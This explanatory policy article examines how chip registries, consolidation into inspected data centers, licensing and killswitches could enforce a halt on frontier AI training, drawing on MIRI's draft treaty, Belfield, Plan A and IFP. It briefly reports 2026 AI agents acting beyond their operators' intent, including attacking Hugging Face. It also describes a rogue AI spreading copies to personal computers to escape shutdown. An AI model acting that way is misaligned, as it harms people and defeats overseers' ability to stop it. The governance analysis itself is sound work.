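# Registering and consolidating AI chips so that a halt on AI development could be enforced

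## AI chips, clusters and what a halt would have to stop

A halt on AI development would be a binding order, from one government or several acting together, to stop specified work on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Developers produce these models through very large computations on specialized chips, which are physical goods with owners and locations. Plans to enforce a halt therefore start with the hardware. Some would record who owns the chips, some would gather them into a limited number of monitored data centers, and some would require a license to run a large group of them.

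### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplications and additions done in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Such chips cost $10,000 to $40,000 each in 2023, according to an essay published that year in the magazine Asterisk. Some gaming processors calculate about as fast but exchange data with other chips much more slowly, a serious handicap because a large model does not fit on one chip. In 2022, AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. A rule that covered only AI chips would not affect phones or game consoles.

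A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Amazon's cloud business announced a 20,000-H100 cluster whose servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Clusters have grown quickly. If the trends up to 2025 continue, the largest one in 2030 will hold two million chips and need 9 gigawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

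A training run is the computation that produces a model. The model starts as a large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. For weeks or months, the cluster works through the training data in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the rule that FLOP equals FLOP per second multiplied by time.

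An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip can do about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. For 10,000 chips running for 100 days:

10,000 chips × 100 days × 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is a ceiling. If the cluster sustains 40 percent of its peak speed, the total falls to about 3.4 × 10²⁵.

The same calculation can show how many chips a training run of a given size needs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of peak performance, a run of that size takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8,000 for a year. A developer can use fewer chips for longer, so limiting the size of a cluster does not by itself limit the size of a run.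 Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated that ten H100s could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a year.

Most AI chips now on sale are not H100s, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the H100's computing performance as two. On this measure, the research organization Epoch AI put the world's stock at over 15 million in January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. The conversion needs care because Nvidia also quotes a speed twice as high for the same chip, which *peak FLOPS* traces to a convention of counting operations the chip skips. The measure also leaves out memory and connection speed, which both matter for training. Epoch AI's figure is a count of sales built from financial reports and analysts' estimates, so nobody enforcing a halt could use it to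 find a particular chip.

### Training a model and running it

Training produces a file of weights. Running the trained model to answer a question or write code is called inference. One copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, but a service with millions of users needs many thousands. Inference takes up most AI computing. Amazon's cloud business once put it at 90 percent of its workload, and Google at 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning, but both figures predate ChatGPT.

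A halt would most likely stop training and leave inference running. That is the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article by members of a research group that wants a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. People could keep using the AI they already have. Sastry and colleagues give a more general reason for acting at the training stage. A frontier training run ties up a very large machine for months, while anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run a copy on modest hardware that regulators are unlikely to find.

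Today's chips can be used for both training and inference. A cluster can train a model one week and serve customers the next, so a list of chips would not show which ones a halt order covers. Internet traffic can help distinguish the two uses, because serving customers requires it constantly, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. A determined developer could try to fake the traffic, but the Mint article argues that this would be unlikely to work at scale, since the developer would have to pass off hundreds of thousands of chips as an inference business for months or years.

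A halt order would also have to define training. Developers first "pretrain" a model on a huge body of data and then improve it in further stages, which an order covering only pretraining would not restrict. Some restrictions would apply to the use of models rather than to training hardware. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress to bar developers from using their frontier models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Such a rule would cover some inference inside the developer's own offices, which a count of chips would not reveal.

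### Four properties that make chips governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of chips allow governments to control them in ways they cannot control data, algorithms or talent.

Large clusters are detectable because they occupy buildings the size of several football fields, use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, and need permits and a grid connection. Only around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But an operator might build underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite photograph does not show whether a data center holds AI chips or the ordinary servers that fill most data centers.

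Chips are *excludable*, meaning their holder can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. This isn't true of published algorithms, such as the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Of the four properties, excludability matters most for a halt, because a run stops when its chips stop. But it helps an authority only if the holder obeys or officials can get into the building.

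AI chips are also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count them and look up their specifications, so a law can set a numerical threshold for computing power. But computing power is a rough proxy for dangerous capability, which is what the law is meant to limit. As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a threshold that made sense one year may be too high a few years later.

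Finally, AI chips come from a *concentrated supply chain*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. An authority could record new chips as they leave a handful of factories, but this would miss the chips already sold. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable even to locate many of the hundreds of thousands sold by then, and the stock has grown many times over since.

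### What a registry, consolidation and a license would each provide

Suppose a government orders every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to stop by midnight.

With a chip registry, an official record of who owns AI chips and where they are, a government enforcing a halt knows which owners to contact. It can rank them by capacity and set aside those with too few chips to matter. The registry doesn't show what the chips are being used for, and often it doesn't show who is using them. Most AI developers rent their computing from cloud companies, and the registry would list the cloud company. Entries also go out of date when owners don't report changes. If an owner moved 5,000 chips in the spring without reporting it, officials would go to the old site and find the chips gone.

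Consolidation means housing the chips in a limited number of declared and monitored data centers, whoever owns them. Officials then have a short list of buildings, perhaps with inspectors already inside, and can check that a cluster is idle or shut off its power themselves. Once the rules confine large clusters to declared sites, a large cluster anywhere else is also a violation, and nobody has to prove what it was computing. How small a cluster must be to stay outside these sites is disputed; some proposals for an international halt set the limit as low as 16 H100-equivalents.

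A cluster license is permission from a public authority to operate a cluster above a set size, on stated conditions. These can include a suspension clause, which lets the authority order operations to stop and which the operator agrees to in advance. Without the clause, the government would have to find its authority in some other law, and the training run might finish while the matter was still in court. Licensing would not identify operators who never applied, so enforcement would still depend on a registry or inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a different kind of licensing scheme, in which an AI developer has to register before a cloud company may rent it computing power on a large scale.

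A country can register AI chips, consolidate them, or give officials the power to shut them off without doing the other two. Executive Order 14110 came closest to creating a registry by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. The order's reporting rule did not require companies to move any chips or allow officials to shut them off.

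### Where the registry idea came from

The registry began as one part of a system for checking compliance with rules on training. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that AI chips should occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and that inspectors should examine a random sample of chips to see whether any had taken part in a forbidden training run. The sample would have to be drawn from a complete list of chips, which Shavit called a "chip-owner directory". It would track each chip from the factory through packaging and sale, link the chip's unique number to its final owner, and record any later resale or breakage. He calculated that if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 90 percent probability. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects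 nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors.

Those inspectors would catch the run within 30 days after it ended, which is soon enough to punish a violation but too late to halt it. Shavit noted that inspectors could catch a run while it was still going by aiming to detect runs a fraction of the forbidden size, though this would require more inspections.

The 2023 essay in Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, explained Shavit's scheme to general readers and put the registry first. Makers already mark their chips with numbers that are hard to remove, and governments already keep registers of cars and fissile material. A government agency would most likely keep the chip registry. The essay added that developers should preregister large training runs. It came close to the idea of a halt by suggesting that officials might stop a training run midway, in the same way that the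 US government found the data centers behind Silk Road, an online drug market, and forced them to shut the site down.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed making the registry international. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger open to audit. They were more cautious than the earlier writers. They left open how to fix an identifier to a chip cheaply without damaging it, and they asked what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with the records. They thought it unlikely that a factory would secretly make unregistered "ghost chips", because advanced chips are so hard to make. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *Artificial intelligence*, is worded less confidently on this point and mentions a possible black market in ghost chips. It also describes all the proposals as "exploratory".

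### Why the question became practical in 2026

Alarm about AI grew in 2026 after AI agents did things their operators had not intended, including attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing the technology, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with draft rules. By the autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for regulation to slow the training of new models, according to Nautilus. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident lay behind the delay, and he still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic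 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day pretraining began. That is a fair objection to any pause a company declares for itself. A registry alone would not answer it, because chips stay at the same address whether or not they are training. In an Associated Press-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nautilus reported in November that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow it by regulation. The three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

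## The case for consolidating chips under an international halt

The most detailed plan for consolidating chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants a halt as soon as governments can agree on one. MIRI expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. In November 2025, its technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Some developers had already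 completed runs above the 10²⁴ limit, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models during the halt, which might last for decades.

Nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low and apply it to everyone. They estimate that an American halt would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Because the two governments don't trust each other, each must be able to check on the other. Software is easy to copy and hide, so these checks have to rely on the chips. Inspectors cannot reliably monitor today's chips from a distance and have to visit them, which is only possible if the chips are in a manageable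 number of places. Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying every AI chip in existence.

They also want the chips where other countries can reach them. If a government broke the agreement, the others could disable a few known sites much more easily than thousands of scattered servers, and that prospect might deter violations. A companion draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, refers more bluntly to destroying the chips.

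The proposed halt would begin before developers train a dangerous model, because a ban on training would not be enough afterward. Governments would then also have to control how people used the model, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

### What Article V would require

Article V of the draft, on consolidation, covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips share a site, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. A university laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each in one building would be exactly at the limit, and a third server would put it over. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The main reason for the limit is that 16 chips would need about two years to complete a forbidden run. The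 article applies regardless of what the owner uses the chips for, and the draft lists every supercomputer as an example of a covered cluster.

The government has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find the laboratory's cluster and bring it into a declared facility. It must also give the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections, a register of all its covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the chips' location, type, number, connections and any serial numbers. An appendix allows until the second year to register the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the article. The paper describes many of its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

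Where the chips end up depends mostly on cluster size. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, and inspectors install cameras and other equipment there. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 must move into larger shared sites. Whoever owns them, chips must leave any building that inspectors cannot adequately secure or monitor. As a guide to accessibility, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country still has too many sites to monitor, the agency can tell it to merge some.

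The laboratory's 24 chips would therefore leave the campus. The university would still own them, and its researchers would use them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do. Governments could offer cheap electricity to encourage the move, or buy the chips outright. The paper doesn't present the move as a heavy burden, but the researchers would face new limits. A training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

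Once the chips are in place, anyone who wants to move them must give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval, and inspectors can watch the transfer. In an emergency, the owner can move them first and report it as soon as practicable. Broken chips count as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction, and owners may not salvage or resell parts without permission. Otherwise, an owner could write off 500 chips as faulty, repair them and use them elsewhere.

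The article also recommends that countries avoid housing AI chips in the same building as ordinary computers, because mixing them may make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. It cites as a precedent START I, the 1991 American-Soviet arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. The rule on separating hardware is the least strict in the article. Many data centers already mix the two kinds, and the article acknowledges that separating them might cause more trouble than it saves.

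Owners of up to 16 H100-equivalents could keep them at home or in the office, provided they don't link them into a larger cluster or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these chips but would not have to register each one. The draft would therefore not create the complete chip directory that Shavit proposed in 2023. New chips would be tracked from the factory to a declared site, but older ones would be recorded only if they belong to a covered cluster.

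### Compulsory declaration and physical access

Article V requires owners to declare their chips and lets foreign inspectors observe the consolidation. The inspectors can check inventories, accompany local officials and ask for the records of each transfer. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declaration because some owners would refuse and rivals would not believe the declarations of those who agreed. The United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, and the agreement could collapse even if neither was cheating.

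Physical access might become less important if chips could report their own location and use. But the owner of an existing chip could decline the firmware update that added this feature, and a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate by Onni Aarne and others that adequate features would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then retrofit old chips in one or two years, if somebody was already tracking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, also says that officials would have to locate chips before retrofitting them, through owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers. So even a government that hoped to rely on better chips later would have to find the present ones first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge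 that remote monitoring could eventually replace consolidation.

Inspectors inside a data center may still be unable to tell what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* contrasts them with nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and infer whether it is meant for power stations or bombs. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. The draft's Article VII offers several partial remedies. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs far more data exchange than inference. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule makes consolidation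 useful even if the monitoring technology works poorly, because anyone in the room can check that a machine has no power. Switching the chips off would also shut down any ordinary services running on them.

These methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than the use of an existing model for forbidden AI research. In August 2025 the authors thought this gap was tolerable because models then did not seem capable enough to help much with that research. They also warned that monitoring would get harder and more expensive the longer AI advanced before an agreement took effect, and that it might become impossible.

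The draft's treatment of secret sites is a more serious weakness. Military and intelligence data centers could get "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and more automated monitoring instead, but a government that meant to cheat would probably do it there. A country that suspected an undeclared site elsewhere could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the Executive Council would have to approve it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on each country's spies and on whistleblowers to detect cheating that inspectors could not. Blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion but would not show what was at the site.

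### When a state withdraws

Article XV would let a state leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it would have to give up the means of building superintelligence, either by sending its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the Executive Council approved or by making them permanently unusable. According to the paper proposing the treaty, no known earlier treaty requires so much of a departing member. After leaving, the state could still face what the draft calls protective actions, which as a last resort include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities.

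A government that leaves the agreement because it wants to build superintelligence has little reason to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. If chips were consolidated, the other members would at least know which buildings to watch or attack, though consolidation cannot force a state to comply. Under the trade rules, members could normally sell each other chips but would need the Council's consent for each sale of chipmaking equipment, because a country that built up its own chip industry and then left could make new chips for years.

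The paper also describes three stronger measures, which it treats as optional and leaves out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install "killswitches" in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could have locks that stay open only while several countries keep renewing a license. Or countries could house their most important AI infrastructure in a third country, which could seize it if the owner withdrew from the treaty.

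A mutual killswitch would let the United States or China shut off the other's chips without its consent. Article VII also mentions remote shutoff, but puts it under the Executive Council, where either country could veto its use against itself. A mutual switch would be hard to accept, however, because each country would be giving its main rival the power to cut off its AI services in an unrelated dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a less drastic alternative, in which chips automatically block forbidden computations. A country with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without the restriction, but only gradually, which would give the others time to react. Officials would still have to track the chips to some degree.

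### The breakout objection

Some people who favor a halt might consider the draft too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. A country could keep to the agreement for years, then expel the inspectors and start a large training run before anyone stopped it. Arms-control experts call this breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, which would give other countries plenty of time to intervene.

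The draft's own figures show how short the time could be. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours. At that speed it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. By then, it could be halfway through the run. The government would have to remove the slow connections installed by inspectors before starting, and nobody knows whether a run of that size, or one a hundred times larger, would produce a superintelligence. But the warning time would still be weeks or months rather than years.

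Scher and colleagues reply that they are "optimistic" about strong verification backed by the political will to enforce it. They kept the chips in their proposal because people benefit from existing AI, and because they think governments are more likely to accept a treaty that preserves it. The Executive Council could cap annual chip production to limit the danger. Scher and colleagues admit they may not have struck the best balance.

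Their reply is more convincing for a small country than for the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. A coalition led by those two could probably stop a third country within weeks, by sanctions or by force. But if one of them broke the halt, the other would have to attack data centers on the soil of a nuclear power. With the chips consolidated, it would know where to strike, but the decision would be no easier. Someone who expects one of the two to break the halt eventually has good reason to prefer the killswitches or dismantling the chips.

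### The costs the authors accept

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead in AI, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak commercial or military secrets. Governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI hardware in a few places and tracks researchers. On this last point, Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence.

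Whether the costs are justified depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The paper argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify them, and at that level it is hard to disagree. Readers who think the risk is far lower, or who doubt that superintelligence is close, will see much less reason to accept the same costs.

They also concede that the plan assumes frontier AI will continue to need many chips. The computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, by the estimate they use. They would therefore restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign. MIRI's summary describes a possible gradual approach, in which the United States and China would first track chips at home and notify each other of large training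 runs, and negotiate limits later.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Chip controls could start without a halt. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let frontier training continue under supervision. Countries would regulate their own AI developers, and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify their rules. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Losing imports would be a stronger threat than in most industries because, for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, Belfield counts 6 to 59 makers for each of the products that nuclear exporters control.

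Belfield would introduce the chip agreement in four phases. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identifier and an entry in a registry. Officials would then record each change of custody and carry out random audits. In the third phase, chips would gain built-in security features, and in the fourth, the agreement would back up the international agency's monitoring. Belfield concedes that the institutions he describes may take years or decades to build, but he argues that governments can get there in small steps and have already taken the first ones. The chip agreement, for instance, would build on existing export controls.

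The main incentive in both plans is access to advanced chips, which a country gets only if it accepts supervision. But Belfield's agreement is aimed at the 5 to 10 largest companies and has no equivalent of Article V, so a university could keep its 24 chips on campus. He does recommend halting training runs that break the rules. His registry and audits would help a government find the chips involved, but would not put inspectors next to them.

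*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes Belfield's proposal and several similar ones for depending on technology that is not yet good enough, such as chips that measure their own use and ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets. This criticism applies mainly to the later phases of Belfield's plan, since a registry and audits need little new technology. It applies less to MIRI's draft, because inspectors can order chips shut off when the technology fails. If governments wanted a halt next year, Belfield's plan would give them a partial list of chips and the power to refuse new ones. A country that had already stockpiled chips could keep training on them for as long as they remained useful.

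## The case for preparing controls now and deciding on a halt later

MIRI's draft treaty has governments agree on a halt first and gather the chips afterward. Under other proposals, governments would now build the means to stop or slow AI development and decide later whether to use them.

The main argument is that a president could order a halt in a day, but finding the chips, getting inspectors into data centers and developing monitoring equipment that rival governments trust would take years. If the danger never arrives, preparing will have meant some government spending and extra paperwork for companies. But a government that faces the danger unprepared cannot enforce a halt, no matter how many people want one, or it may act anyway and do it badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), warns that governments without groundwork would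 fail to coordinate or would fall back on "much worse mechanisms".

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Aarne similarly estimates that adequate chip features would take two to five years. These forecasts concern equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet, so they could easily be off by years. But a government that started in the middle of a crisis could finish in time only if the work took far less time than forecast.

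The essay *Radical Optionality* goes further. It argues that if AI may change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within decades, then almost anything governments do to improve the odds of a good outcome is justified. That argument is too broad, because it would also justify confiscating every chip tomorrow. The essay's first recommendations are much milder, starting with reporting rules that would better inform regulators without hindering innovation.

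### What the AI companies' employees asked for

The idea has broad support inside the industry. Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

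The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Their central request also doesn't mention a chip registry or consolidation, and leaves the choice of tools to whoever does the work.

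This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures. Someone who wants a halt next year could sign it, and so could Amodei, who opposes a pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, arguing that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world needs to slow it. Asking the government to develop tools also burdens a company much less than accepting limits on its own training runs.

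IFP split the letter into three claims and checked each. The first is that companies are close to fully automating their research, which IFP considers uncertain but supported by evidence. A simple model by the research organization METR projects that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but Epoch AI's measurements as of August 2026 showed no recent acceleration in what AI can do. The other two claims, that automated research would be dangerous and that an option to slow it is a good response, rest mostly on qualitative arguments. IFP could not rule them out and thought that was enough to justify preparing.

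### The parts of an off switch

MIRI calls the means of carrying out a halt an "off switch". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 separate measures that such a switch could involve, sorted by three capacities that a government might need. The first is the ability to restrict training, so that developers cannot produce new models. The second is the ability to restrict inference, to prevent misuse of existing models or to keep those models from doing AI research without supervision. The third is the ability to restrict post-training, the stages in which developers improve a model after pretraining.

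The controls a government needs depend on how late it acts. Suppose officials discover that a model already in use can design biological weapons. A ban on new training runs would not stop people from using that model, so officials would have to restrict inference. They would also have to restrict post-training to prevent anyone from making the model more capable. Enforcing any of these restrictions would require knowing where the chips are.

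Barnett and colleagues grade the technology behind each measure. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that putting the measure into practice would take significant effort, and "low" that nobody has even a working prototype. They rate 15 of the 35 measures high, 12 medium and 8 low. The main ones that apply to existing chips and data centers are these:

| Readiness | Measures |
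|---|---|
| High | Tracking shipments through chipmakers and distributors; inspecting data centers periodically; monitoring them continuously; installing controls there, such as killswitches |
| Medium | Consolidating chips in declared data centers; deciding which data centers need monitoring |
| Low | Chips that report their own location; limits built into chips; software that monitors or restricts what chips do |

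By this assessment, a government could start a registry with existing technology. Consolidation would be harder but would not need a breakthrough. But the grades cover only technology. Barnett and colleagues also give a "high" to shutting down chip factories, which would be a very hard decision for any government.

They then compare five plans for restricting AI, three by other authors and two of their own. All five depend on tracking chips, monitoring data centers or restricting chip production, and most need some technology that is in the bottom row or is equally undeveloped. One of their own plans, the Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that governments do little until AI has already caused substantial harm. Governments would then deal with the emergency first and set up worldwide monitoring of chips afterward. If the monitoring technology were good enough by then, they could let approved work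 continue. Otherwise, they might have to switch the chips off completely.

The other option, a moratorium on making new AI chips, depends much less on a registry. Each government would only have to check that the factories had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium alone might delay dangerous AI by decades. But it works only if the chips needed to build dangerous AI don't exist yet, so it becomes less useful every year. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow tenfold within two years.

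An appendix on emergencies shows where chip records would stop being useful. If a rogue AI were running in a few data centers, officials could find the hardware and shut it off without much technical difficulty. If copies had spread to personal computers, officials might have to cut power to parts of the grid, and even that might not work.

Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because it "will only become more difficult if delayed", and they want engineers to start developing chips with built-in controls. They leave open when a halt should begin and which of the plans governments should adopt. This is a more modest request than MIRI's later treaty, and a government could agree to it without accepting MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

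### Plan A's rules for chips

*AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, shows how the parts might fit together. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but speaks only for himself, explained it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and described its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

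The rules would apply to a chip from the factory onward. Suppose a cloud company orders 1,000 new chips. The factory must be registered with the government, accept inspections and ship only to licensed customers. The cloud company must also register and accept inspections, and it needs the government's permission to sell 200 of the chips later. The chips go into a registered data center, which must be very secure against cyberattacks to pass inspection. If anyone trains AI models there, the operator must publish basic facts, such as the size of the training runs, and be able to prove that the chips are running the code it claims.

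American and Chinese auditors would check all this in each other's countries. To find chips sold before the agreement, the two governments would look for the largest data centers, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would then move these chips into licensed data centers, called whitesites, that the other country could inspect. Plan A would therefore register and consolidate nearly all AI chips.

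Plan A would also have the chips eventually run cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Until that software is ready, the data centers would have cruder killswitches or some other feature that makes them easy to stop. Mutual killswitches are one of Plan A's basic rules, while MIRI's treaty paper treats them as optional.

The strongest argument for a mutual shutoff is that it addresses the weakest part of MIRI's treaty, which is enforcement against a nuclear-armed country. If China or the United States caught the other breaking the agreement, it could stop the chips without bombing a data center. Neither government would have to rely on the other's goodwill, which is why Alexander calls the arrangement "trustless". But a government planning to cheat would control the building and would start by disabling the switch, so the shutoff would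 still depend on auditors being there to notice. As with MIRI's version, either country could also misuse the shutoff in an unrelated dispute.

Most of Plan A would come later, since even in its scenario governments don't take it seriously until 2028 or 2029. Until then, Alexander writes, its supporters want to make the plan known and take "low-risk, reversible steps" that would make decisive action possible later. He doesn't list these steps, but the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* gives some idea of them. It names chip tracking, on-chip mechanisms and an international chip registry as examples of what such an agreement would need. Engineers would also have to finish the equipment for monitoring whitesites, which Alexander estimates will take one to two years. He has recommended grants to organizations working on this equipment, so he may be inclined to optimism.

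Under Plan A, the two countries would have their chips in monitored buildings years before they paused AI development. In the early 2030s, they would let companies keep training better models, up to a capability limit that would rise at the same rate in both countries. They would pause only in the mid-2030s, when models had reached roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and would use those models to work on making more powerful AI safe. Critics have called the plan's chip rules a surveillance state. Alexander replies that governments already regulate drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a record of every sale.

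### Verification as insurance

IFP is far less convinced that anyone will need to slow AI down. It stresses that a slowdown could mean losing benefits such as new cures for diseases, and it does not recommend one now. Instead, in 2026 it made 23 recommendations that it thinks would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. A blog post titled *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents them.

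IFP set five conditions for any early step. The step should target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. It should not put more careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. These conditions rule out much of what MIRI and the AI Futures Project would eventually do. Forcing a university to move its chips, for instance, would be hard to call low-cost if the danger never appeared.

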